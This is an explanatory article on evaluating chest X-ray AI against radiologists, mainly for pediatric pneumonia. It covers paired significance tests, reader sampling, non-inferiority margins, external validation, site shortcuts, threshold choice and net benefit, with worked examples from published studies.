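Neither of these studies tested children with suspected pneumonia. The closest paediatric retest is *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, in which sensitivity barely changed when the researchers asked again after two days and after two months. But they compared totals and did not report how often the answer for each film stayed the same. If 30 of the 380 answers had changed from yes to no and another 30 from no to yes, the number of positive answers would be the same, even though 16% of the patients got a different answer.

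The more recent *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used written questions about lung disease instead of images. Reviewers judged two rounds of answers clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. Those figures are much higher than the 46% to 71% from 2025, but giving consistent written advice is a different task from consistently reading a faint shadow on a child's X-ray.

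## What does a statistically significant difference show?

A model and a group of radiologists almost never get the same score, and a different set of children would change the gap between them. Researchers use significance tests to judge whether the gap is bigger than chance could easily produce.

Suppose a model and a group of readers interpret the same 1,000 radiographs, 200 of which show pneumonia. The readers give one joint answer per radiograph.

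| | Readers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias found (of 200) | 170 | 155 |
| False alarms (of 800) | 120 | 75 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 85% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 88% |

### Counting the films that separate them

A significance test starts by assuming that there is no real difference (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) points out that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value also doesn't measure how large or important the difference is.

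In the example, the model and the readers are both right on 820 films and both wrong on 90. Those films can't help to decide who is more accurate. That leaves 90 discordant pairs, of which the model alone is right on 60 and the readers alone on 30. If the two sides were equally accurate, each of these films would be like a coin toss, and a split of about 45 to 45 would be the likeliest result. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

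McNemar's statistic = (model alone right − readers alone right)² ÷ (model alone right + readers alone right)

Here it is 30² ÷ 90, or 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The model's lead in accuracy is very unlikely to be luck.

An ordinary chi-squared test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from two separate groups of 1,000 children. It gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the same scores because it doesn't account for how often both answers for a child were right or both were wrong.

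*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (Giuliani, Masci and colleagues, 2026) uses chi-squared tests to compare Lunit's software with two junior radiologists on the same 500 films, mostly of adults. For partly collapsed lung, the reported percentages are consistent with 57 cases, of which the software found 49 and one radiologist found 40. The reported p-value, 0.042, matches an unpaired test. A paired test could have given a p-value from 0.004 to 0.11, depending on how many cases both the software and the radiologist missed, which the paper doesn't report.

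### More accurate, but missing more pneumonias

The model in the example is significantly more accurate than the readers, but it misses 15 more children with pneumonia. Its accuracy is higher because it raises 45 fewer false alarms.

McNemar's test can also compare sensitivity, using only the 200 pneumonia films. Suppose only the readers are right on 20 of these films and only the model is right on 5. The statistic is 15² ÷ 25, or 9, and p is about 0.003, this time in the readers' favour. So the model is significantly more accurate than the readers overall but significantly less sensitive.

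The model's lead in accuracy also depends on prevalence. If more than about 43% of the films showed pneumonia, the readers would be more accurate than the model. At 62.5%, the prevalence in the Guangzhou test set, the readers would still be 85% accurate, while the model would be 82% accurate.

Giuliani and colleagues found the same split. Lunit's software had a sensitivity of 96.9%, against 80.6% and 82.9% for the two radiologists, but its specificity was only 63.9%, against 93.2% and 95.5%. All four differences had p-values below 0.001. Whether fewer missed cases are worth the extra false alarms is a clinical question and can't be decided from the p-values.

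### Tests for AUCs and other scores

McNemar's test needs yes-or-no answers, so it can't compare two AUCs. An AUC depends on how each pneumonia film's score compares with each normal film's. The example has 160,000 such pairs, but they come from only 1,000 films, so the pairs are far from independent.

DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, estimates how uncertain an AUC is. For each pneumonia film, it calculates the share of normal films that score lower, and for each normal film, the share of pneumonia films that score higher. The more these shares vary from film to film, the less certain the AUC is. When two models score the same films, the test also accounts for how much their shares rise and fall together, which makes it a paired test.

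The bootstrap works for almost any score, including F1 and kappa. A computer draws 1,000 films at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some films appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the difference in score between the model and the readers on that sample, then repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences is a 95% confidence interval. In the example, the interval for the model's lead in accuracy runs from about 1 to 5 points, which is more informative than the p-value alone.

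If some children have several films, as in the Guangzhou dataset, the computer should resample children instead of films. Films of the same child tend to be similarly easy or hard to read, so treating them as unrelated makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### Small leads and large test sets

Christodoulou and colleagues checked how well significance tests would support published claims that a new model beats older ones. They examined 126 papers on image classification from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging. Only 13% reported a significance test. The new model's typical lead was one percentage point of accuracy, and the typical test set had 500 images.

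On 500 films, a lead of one percentage point is five films. If one model is right on 15 films that the other gets wrong, and the other is right on 10 that the first gets wrong, p is about 0.32. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that in 86% of the papers, there was more than a 5% chance that the winning model was no better than the runner-up, and in 58% the chance was more than 30%. They didn't have the models' answers, so they used a private dataset to estimate how often two models are right on the same images. They calculate that a team would need at least eight times as many images to support a one-point lead. With 4,000 films, and 120 and 80 in place of 15 and 10, p falls to about 0.005.

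In very large test sets, by contrast, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. On 100,000 films, with the same 9% discordant as in the first example, a lead of only 0.2 percentage points would be significant.

### Readers are a sample too

McNemar's test on 1,000 films can show that a model is more accurate than the particular radiologists who read them. But a hospital usually wants to know how the model compares with radiologists in general, and a study includes only a small sample of them.

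Suppose radiologists' accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points. With four readers, the standard error of their average is 5 ÷ √4, or 2.5 points. For a sample this small, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors, or 8 points, each way. If the four average 85%, the average for all radiologists could be from 77% to 93%, so a model that scores 88% could be better or worse than that average. Having the four read more radiographs wouldn't narrow the interval, because this uncertainty comes from having only four people. With ten readers, the interval would extend about 3.6 points each way, and with twenty, about 2.3.

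Real readers can vary by more than this. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), individual readers' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Obuchowski (2000) concluded that four readers are usually too few when readers vary a lot.

A single reader can strongly affect a comparison, as a study of children's abdominal X-rays shows. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* compared a model with three radiologists at detecting intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The radiologists' combined specificity was 77.1%, significantly lower than the model's 81.7% (p < 0.001). But their individual scores were 55%, 87.2% and 89%, so two of the three did better than the model, though not significantly. If we treat the three as a sample of radiologists, the uncertainty in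 their average is about 48 percentage points either way, so the study provides very little evidence about how the model compares with radiologists in general.

Multireader multicase analysis accounts for the sampling of both readers and films. Usually, every reader interprets every film. To compare the readers with a model, researchers subtract the model's score from each reader's score on the same films. They then estimate how much these differences vary between readers and how much they would change with a new set of films. They can estimate the effect of the films by leaving out each one in turn and recalculating. The analysis also accounts for the way a hard set of films lowers all the readers' scores together, a problem that adding more readers can't fix.

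*Standalone CAD*, a chapter of an online statistics book, compares nine radiologists with a program that looks for tumours on mammograms. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the radiologists correctly located 71% of the tumours and the program 59%. When the analysis accounted only for differences between readers, p was 0.00015. When it also accounted for the choice of mammograms, p rose to 0.04, and the interval for the radiologists' lead widened from 8–16 points to 0.4–23 points.

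Researchers can calculate in advance the sample size a study needs to detect a given difference, using software described in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018). More readers can partly make up for fewer films, and vice versa, but the results of a study with very few readers will remain uncertain.

### Many tests, one lucky result

If there is no real difference, a single test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. A team that compares a model with each of six radiologists on seven findings makes 42 comparisons for sensitivity alone. If the model and the radiologists were equally good and the tests were unrelated, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 88%.

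One remedy is Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, used it to compare a commercial program, hChestXR, with an emergency physician on eight findings in 920 adults. CT scans provided the reference standard. These are four of their comparisons of sensitivity:

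| Finding | Found by AI alone | Found by physician alone | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 31 | 5 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Fluid around the lung | 51 | 28 | 0.013 | 0.064 |
| Consolidation | 60 | 42 | 0.092 | 0.367 |
| Lung opacity | 48 | 49 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The AI's lead on fluid around the lung was significant before the correction but not after it. The lead may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the uncorrected p-value of 0.013. The AI's lead over this physician on pneumothorax is convincing. The study had only one human reader, so it can't show how the AI compares with emergency physicians in general.

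Trying several thresholds creates the same problem, because each one is another chance to get a good result. Many teams choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Choosing it on the test films, as the Freiburg team did, inflates the result. If a model scores films at random, its sensitivity and specificity should average 50%. But if a team picks the best threshold on 20 pneumonia films and 20 normal ones, the average will typically be about 59%. Damar and Yaman avoided this by using the manufacturer's preset threshold.

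### A sensitivity of 100%, from six cases

In *Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?*, Kvak, Chromcová and colleagues (2023) tested Carebot AI CXR against six radiologists on 956 films of adults from a Czech hospital. Carebot funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The researchers collected all the suitable films from one month, which is good practice but left very few cases of the rarer findings.

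The program's sensitivity for partly collapsed lung was 100%, but there were only six cases, so the 95% interval ran from 62% to 100%. A program with a true sensitivity of 62% would still find all six about 6% of the time. The program also found both cases of air under the skin, with an interval from 37% to 100%.

With so few cases, even a large gap proves little. One radiologist found three of the six collapsed lungs, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.000 for the difference from the program. But the program found all six, so the two disagreed on only three films, all in the program's favour. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the exact McNemar p-value is 0.25. Another radiologist found one of the two cases of air under the skin, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.046. No result on two cases can be significant with this test, because it takes at least six disagreements,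 all favouring the same side, to bring p below 0.05.

The results for consolidation are more informative, though there were still only 22 cases. The program and one of the mid-level radiologists each found 19 of them, but the program's specificity was 85.4% and the radiologist's was 97.9%.

### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "as good as"

A small study will often miss a real difference. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a test in which software found 87.5% of fractures and an expert radiologist found 77.1%, with a p-value of 0.181. A gap of about ten percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the study was too small to tell whether it was real. The result therefore doesn't show that the two were equally good.

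To show that a model is about as good as radiologists, researchers need to set a non-inferiority margin beforehand, which is how much worse the model could score and still be acceptable. They then calculate a confidence interval for the model's score minus the radiologists' score. With a margin of 5 points, the model is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −5. A model with an interval from −3 to +4 passes, but one with an interval from −12 to +2 fails, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. Equivalence also requires the whole interval to lie below +5.

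The margin should depend on the consequences of the errors. A 5-point margin on sensitivity allows the model to miss pneumonia in up to five more of every 100 children who have it. In the 1,000-film example, the model would pass a 5-point margin on accuracy but fail it on sensitivity, where it is 7.5 points behind.

*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* used this method properly. The team set a 5-point margin in advance for both sensitivity and specificity, then compared the program with ten radiologists in a multireader analysis. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review, gives the program's sensitivity as 87% and the radiologists' as 76%, and lists the result as "AI superior" for sensitivity. The program's specificity was 70%, against 82% for the radiologists, and this 12-point shortfall is too large to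 meet the 5-point margin.

The same review lists another result as "Noninferior (P=.10)". In that study, the AI correctly cleared 554 of 702 people without the disease, and a radiologist cleared 612. The matching totals suggest that both assessed the same people. If so, the AI's specificity was significantly lower, no matter how many errors they shared.

### How one study found AI both worse and "noninferior"

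Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2023), in *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology*, compared eight commercial models with 204 radiologists from 11 countries on images of adults. In the abstract, they write that radiologists' accuracy was "superior to AI for chest X-ray and mammography" and, in the next sentence, that AI was "noninferior" to all radiologists for chest X-ray.

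The study covered ordinary chest X-rays, mammograms and fluorography (a type of chest X-ray that some countries use for screening). Each radiologist chose to read 20, 50 or 80 images and rated each image from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). For each image, the team took the median rating as the radiologists' answer and the average of the models' scores as the AI's answer.

| | Images analysed | AI's AUC | Radiologists' AUC | p |
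|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.104 |
| Fluorography | 162 | 0.83 | 0.98 | <0.01 |
| Mammography (general radiologists) | 151 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| All three combined | 403 | 0.87 | 0.96 | <0.01 |

"Superior" fits the combined result. For chest X-rays alone, the radiologists scored higher, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.104). "Noninferior" seems to be based on that p-value. Despite the study's title, the paper never states a noninferiority margin, and its null hypothesis was that the two AUCs were equal.

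Judging from the p-value, the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points worse to 1 point better than the radiologists on chest X-rays. The observed gap was 5 points, so the AI would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. The radiologists were probably better on these films, but 90 films were too few to be sure.

Treating every non-significant result as non-inferiority leads to absurd conclusions. On 12 fluorography images, radiologists with five to ten years of experience had an AUC of 1.00, the highest possible score. Their lead over the AI wasn't significant either (p = 0.09), so the same reasoning would make the AI "noninferior" to them.

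Arzamasov and colleagues also write that the AI clearly outperformed novice radiologists. On chest X-rays, the AI had a higher AUC than radiologists with less than a year of experience (0.92 against 0.87), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). Across all three kinds of image, the novices had the higher AUC (0.93 against 0.87).

The thresholds probably favoured the AI slightly. The team used the Youden index on the test images to choose thresholds for both the AI and the radiologists. The AI's scores came in steps of 0.01, while the radiologists' ratings had only five levels, so the AI had far more possible thresholds and more chances for one to perform well by luck. Even so, the AI's sensitivity on chest X-rays was 81%, compared with 88% for the radiologists.

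The chest X-ray test had 185 radiologists, far more than most studies and enough to give a very good measure of how much radiologists differ. But the team combined their ratings into one median per film, and the analysis didn't account for differences between individual readers. The 0.97 is therefore the score for the group's median ratings, and a radiologist reading alone would probably do worse.

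## Does the result hold at another hospital or in younger children?

A significance test can suggest that a model's lead would hold up on more films from the same source, but not that it would hold up at another hospital, where the machines, the patients and the people who label the films may all be different. Researchers check this with external validation, which means testing the model on patients from a hospital or population that supplied none of its training data, and scores often fall when they do.

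### What changes from one hospital to the next

Equipment and image processing affect how bright, sharp or grainy a lung looks. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (Pooch, 2019) compared four large collections of chest X-rays, almost all of adults. The collections differed in brightness, and images in the Spanish one tended to have a mark in the top left corner.

The patients differ too. A hospital that sees a lot of tuberculosis will have pale patches that a model trained elsewhere has rarely met.

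Labelling habits also vary. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) describes a model as an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A new machine changes the images, and a new panel of doctors can also change which label counts as correct for the same image.

The children and the labels often change at the same time. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, researchers repeated their experiments with the public Guangzhou films on films from a children's hospital in Hainan, which used laboratory, X-ray and clinical evidence to settle each diagnosis. For one type of network, the average F1 score was 0.19 lower on the Hainan films, and the F1 for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. The researchers concluded that the good results on the Guangzhou films were "spurious", but the drop could have come from the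 change in children or the change in labels.

### When the hospital itself is the clue

A model can also learn to recognize where a film came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables may degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gave the classic demonstration. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on films, mostly of adults, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They then tested the networks on new films from those places and from Indiana. These are the AUCs:

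| Trained on | NIH films | Mount Sinai films | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one place did significantly worse at the other. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

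The network trained on both sources had an AUC of only 0.733 on the NIH films and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films, but 0.931 when the researchers mixed them. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. The AUC compares pairs of pneumonia and normal films. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the pneumonia film came from Mount Sinai and the normal one from the NIH. A program that gave every Mount Sinai film a high score and every NIH film a low one would get all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that it would reach an AUC of 0.861 using only the source of each film.

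A network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because when the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

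To test whether the networks exploited this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonias were divided between the two sources:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on combined films | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from sources it had trained on, but its score in Indiana did not improve. The score there appeared to fall, though this is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

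A model trained for just one hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test X-rays came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

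Some of the gap in prevalence came from labelling. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to be taken to the X-ray department.

Radiologists would be unlikely to diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. In a comparison on the combined films, the network would score higher for using a cue that is useless in Indiana. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonias, it correctly cleared 71% of the normal films in the combined set but only 23% in Indiana.

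Scores can rise in external validation. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained and tested on messy labels might do better on an outside set of clear, carefully labelled cases. A higher score may therefore just mean that the outside test was easier.

### A Guangzhou model in Nigeria

In *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Guangzhou films and tested it in Ibadan, Nigeria. They started with VGG-19, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, kept its layers fixed, and trained new ones on top to recognize pneumonia. The model classified 86% of the 624 Guangzhou test films correctly, with an AUC of 0.93.

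The team then collected 190 films of children aged three months to five years from a large public hospital and a private imaging centre. A chief resident and a consultant radiologist agreed that 97 showed pneumonia and 93 were normal. On these films, the model's accuracy was 58% and its AUC was 0.65.

The researchers also tested a version with further tuning, which did even worse. The paper gives the counts of right and wrong answers, so anyone can recalculate the other measures:

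| | Before further tuning | After further tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias found (of 97) | 47 | 23 |
| Normal films flagged (of 93) | 29 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 24% |
| Specificity | 69% | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 62% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 53% |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Calling every film pneumonia would have been right 51% of the time. With 190 films, the 95% interval for the first version's accuracy was about 51% to 65%, so the model probably did better than that 51% baseline, but not by much. The tuned version flagged 24% of the films with pneumonia and 17% of the normal films, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

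Togunwa and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.67, which can't be right. F1 always lies between the positive predictive value and the sensitivity, which they give as 0.62 and 0.48 for the first version. A likely explanation is a mistake in the code. A program that called every film pneumonia would have an F1 of 0.85 on the training films, 0.77 on the Guangzhou test films and 0.68 on the Nigerian films, exactly the values they report for the first version.

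The team tuned the model by unlocking the last seven layers of the network and training them further on the same Guangzhou films. It didn't use any Nigerian films for tuning, so the result is not evidence against adapting a model to local children.

Togunwa and colleagues suggest that this made the network forget useful things it had learned from photographs. It seems at least as likely that the network overfit, learning details of its training films that don't apply to others. Its accuracy reached 100% on the training films but stayed at 86% on the Guangzhou test films. The network's loss, a measure that rises sharply with confident mistakes, roughly doubled on the Guangzhou test films and tripled on the Nigerian ones.

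### Why did the score fall in Ibadan?

Togunwa and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in equipment and imaging methods between rich and poor countries. They describe the training films as American, from the University of California San Diego. Kermany worked there, but the children were patients in Guangzhou. Equipment may still explain part of the drop, but the study isn't evidence of a gap between American and Nigerian X-rays.

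The 86% was also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the Guangzhou test films to choose the model's settings. They tried 25 combinations for the first version and 50 for the tuned one, and kept whichever scored highest. Some of the drop would probably have appeared even on new films from Guangzhou.

Nearly all of the decline was in sensitivity. The reported figures imply that the first version's sensitivity fell from 97% in Guangzhou to 48% in Ibadan, while its specificity barely changed, from about 67% to 69%. It was already flagging about a third of healthy children in Guangzhou.

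Several things changed at the same time as the country:

- **Reference panel.** Two radiologists in Ibadan set the right answers, while different physicians had labelled the Guangzhou films. The Ibadan panel might have counted fainter shadows as pneumonia.
- **Ages.** The Ibadan films included babies under one, who have a larger thymus. The Guangzhou children were one to five.
- **Selection.** The Ibadan team excluded pneumonia with complications such as fluid around the lung, which can be easy to see. But it also required clear signs of pneumonia and left out other lung diseases, which should have made the test easier.

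The study can't separate these causes, but a fairly small addition could. The Ibadan radiologists could label 200 of the Guangzhou test films without seeing the original labels. If the model also scored badly against the new labels, labelling habits would explain much of the drop. If it still scored well, the cause would more likely be the Nigerian images or patients.

The Ibadan study is still a useful warning, because the model missed half of the pneumonias even though the films were clear cases and most of the children were the same ages as those in the training set. The study doesn't show how the model compares with a Nigerian doctor, because the only human readers were the two who set the right answers.

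### An adult program in the youngest children

Most commercial programs are made for adults, so testing one on children is another kind of external validation. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the program later tested in Freiburg, on 2,273 films of patients aged 18 or under in Yongin, South Korea. The vendor intended the program for people aged 19 or over, and the team kept the adult score threshold of 15.

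| | Films | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, all ages | 2,273 | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Enlarged hearts left out, all ages | 2,273 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Enlarged hearts left out, over age two | 1,514 | 86.4% | 97.9% |
| Enlarged hearts left out, age two or under | 759 | about 53% | about 84% |

Leaving out enlarged hearts reduced false alarms but slightly lowered sensitivity. The whole rise in sensitivity to 86% came from leaving out the youngest children. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the other results. It is the most important row for a hospital that treats babies, because the program missed or misidentified the abnormality on nearly half of the youngest children's abnormal films.

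The errors are consistent with the anatomy of a small child's chest. The program found 18 of the 20 enlarged hearts but also flagged about 136 normal ones. One of these normal hearts was in a three-month-old and took up 50% of the chest's width, which is normal at that age. In a four-month-old girl, the program labelled a healthy thymus as consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88 out of 100.

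The true figures may be worse. A single radiologist set the reference standard after seeing the program's answers, and could accept or reject each one. Seeing those answers probably made the radiologist agree with the program more often.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this in Freiburg by having the radiologist read the films separately from the program. They also left out children under two. In the abstract, they present the program's sensitivity of 87.5% and specificity of 82.3% as results for the older children, but these figures are for the whole group.

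Accuracy also varied with age in Freiburg. The AUC was 0.91 for children aged two to six and 0.96 for those aged seven to fourteen, and about 95 of the 134 false alarms were in the younger group. Positive predictive value does not reveal this difference. It was 57% in both groups because the younger children had more false alarms but were also about twice as likely to have something wrong.

The program's performance also varied by finding. It detected 122 of 144 consolidations but only 10 of 24 partly collapsed lungs. It found all six masses that widened the middle of the chest but raised 71 false alarms for such masses. The thymus may also explain these false alarms.

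*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of adult AI tools used on children, and 18 reported worse performance. Performance consistently dropped most in children aged two or under. Only seven of the studies used ordinary X-rays alone, and two of these, both from Yongin, shared some films, so there is less independent evidence on chest X-rays than the total of 20 suggests.

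### Why an adult threshold may not suit children

A model can still rank films well at a new hospital and yet give poor yes-or-no answers, because its scores have all shifted up or down. Suppose scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy children and one for children with pneumonia, with peaks two standard deviations apart. The hospital that developed the model put the threshold halfway between them. Here is what happens when the scores change but the threshold doesn't:

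| At the new hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unchanged | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| All scores one standard deviation lower | 50% | 98% | 0.92 |
| All scores one standard deviation higher | 98% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Only healthy children's scores one standard deviation higher | 84% | 50% | 0.76 |

A new threshold would fix everything in the second and third rows but not in the last, which roughly shows the effect a large thymus might have. The best balance in that row is 69% sensitivity and 69% specificity. The girl whose thymus scored 88 would still be a false alarm at 44.5, the threshold that worked best in Freiburg.

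The second row may resemble a real result. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires* describes a September 2026 study by Nazim-E-Alam, who trained a model on the Guangzhou films and chose a threshold that gave 95% sensitivity there. On children's films from Bangladesh and Vietnam, the model still ranked cases usefully, but hardly any scored above the threshold. The AUC alone would not have revealed this failure.

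It isn't clear whether children need a higher or lower threshold than adults. In Freiburg the best threshold was 44.5, well above the adult 15. But Shin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, tested the same program on 7,357 films in Yongin and found that the best thresholds were 15 for nodules, 14 for consolidation, 11 for pneumothorax and 6 for fluid around the lung.

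The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains part of the disagreement. In Freiburg, a film counted as positive if the program reported any of seven findings, so false alarms added up. If each finding had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, 19% of healthy children would get at least one. A higher threshold reduces these false alarms. The Yongin team chose a separate threshold for each finding.

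Thresholds chosen on a few cases are also unreliable. The Yongin team lowered the threshold for pneumothorax in children aged two or under from 15 to 3. This raised sensitivity from 50% to 100% on the films used to choose the new threshold, but only from 40% to 60% on later films. Judging by the percentages, the first set had just eight cases and the second had five, so the new threshold found one more pneumothorax in the later films. It also raised the false alarm rate in young children without a pneumothorax from about 0.3% to 3%.

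This problem also occurs in adults. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested hChestXR on 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. Across the hospitals, sensitivity for consolidation ranged from 43% to 86% and specificity from 73% to 92%. Both lowest figures came from the same Istanbul hospital, where the program found 6 of 14 cases and raised about 77 false alarms. A shift in scores alone would normally raise sensitivity and lower specificity, or the reverse, so a new threshold probably wouldn't have fixed both there. But 14 cases are very few, and the researchers had only the program's yes-or-no answers, so they couldn't try other thresholds.

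Even within one health system, different patients can need different thresholds. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) measured how many extra alerts a lower threshold would produce on 15,786 routine films. The researchers kept lowering the threshold until gaining one more percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than one point. For fluid around the lung, sensitivity rose from 47% to 87% in outpatients and from 76% to 94% in inpatients.

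Reading the score as a probability isn't a safe solution to the problem. A score is well calibrated if about 80% of the films that score 80% show the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found poor calibration in all three tests on two public collections, including overconfident scores for pneumothorax and enlarged hearts.

A hospital with enough labelled films can choose its own threshold on some of them and check it on the rest. Without labels, it can estimate how common pneumonia is and flag that share of films, starting with the highest scores. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tries this approach with models trained on Guangzhou films. In the bell-curve example, if half of the children had pneumonia, flagging the top-scoring half would restore 84% sensitivity and specificity in the second and third rows, but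 only 69% in the last. If only 10% of the children had pneumonia and the hospital still flagged half of the films, at least four in five alarms would be false.

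## What would show that a model is ready for the clinic?

A hospital can pick a threshold that suits its own children and still get no benefit from the model. For a child to be better off, a doctor has to look at the model's answer, believe it when it is right, reject it when it is wrong, and treat the child differently as a result. The new treatment then has to help. Researchers can check each stage, but each needs a different kind of study:

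| What might improve | What to measure | Usual kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity in patients like the clinic's | Test on stored films |
| The accuracy of doctors using the model | The doctors' errors with and without it | Reader study |
| Doctors' decisions | Antibiotics, referrals and further scans | Study in working clinics, ideally randomized |
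| Health and cost | Recovery, complications, deaths and money spent | Large randomized trial with an economic analysis |

Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury proposed a longer version of this hierarchy for all medical imaging in 1991. Most comparisons between models and radiologists, including CheXNet, belong in the top row of the table.

### How bad is a false alarm?

Accuracy counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin popularized in 2006, lets the doctor decide how much each matters. It starts from the treatment threshold, the lowest chance of pneumonia at which the doctor would treat the child. (This is different from the threshold on a model's score.)

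A doctor who would give antibiotics at a 10% chance of pneumonia is willing to treat nine healthy children in order to treat one sick one. Each false alarm therefore cancels one-ninth of a correctly detected pneumonia. One-ninth is the odds of a 10% chance, or 0.10 ÷ 0.90. The formula is:

Net benefit = true positives ÷ patients − (false positives ÷ patients) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

In the earlier example of 1,000 radiographs, 200 of which showed pneumonia, the readers found 170 cases and raised 120 false alarms. The model found 155 and raised 75. At a 10% threshold, the readers' net benefit is 0.170 − 0.120 ÷ 9, or 0.157. Here are the results at three thresholds, along with the result of simply treating every child:

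| Treatment threshold | Readers | Model | Treat every child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.111 |
| 25% | 0.130 | 0.130 | −0.067 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.123 | −0.143 |

At a threshold of 10%, the readers' net benefit is 0.010 higher than the model's, equivalent to finding ten more pneumonias per 1,000 children with no extra false alarms. At 30%, the model is ahead by the equivalent of about four pneumonias per 1,000. They tie at 25% because the readers find 15 more pneumonias but raise 45 more false alarms, and at that threshold three false alarms cancel out one detected case.

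So the model's significantly higher accuracy doesn't make it the better choice for a doctor who worries mainly about missing pneumonia. The threshold at which the readers and the model tie also depends on prevalence. If only 10% of the children had pneumonia, that threshold would be about 13%.

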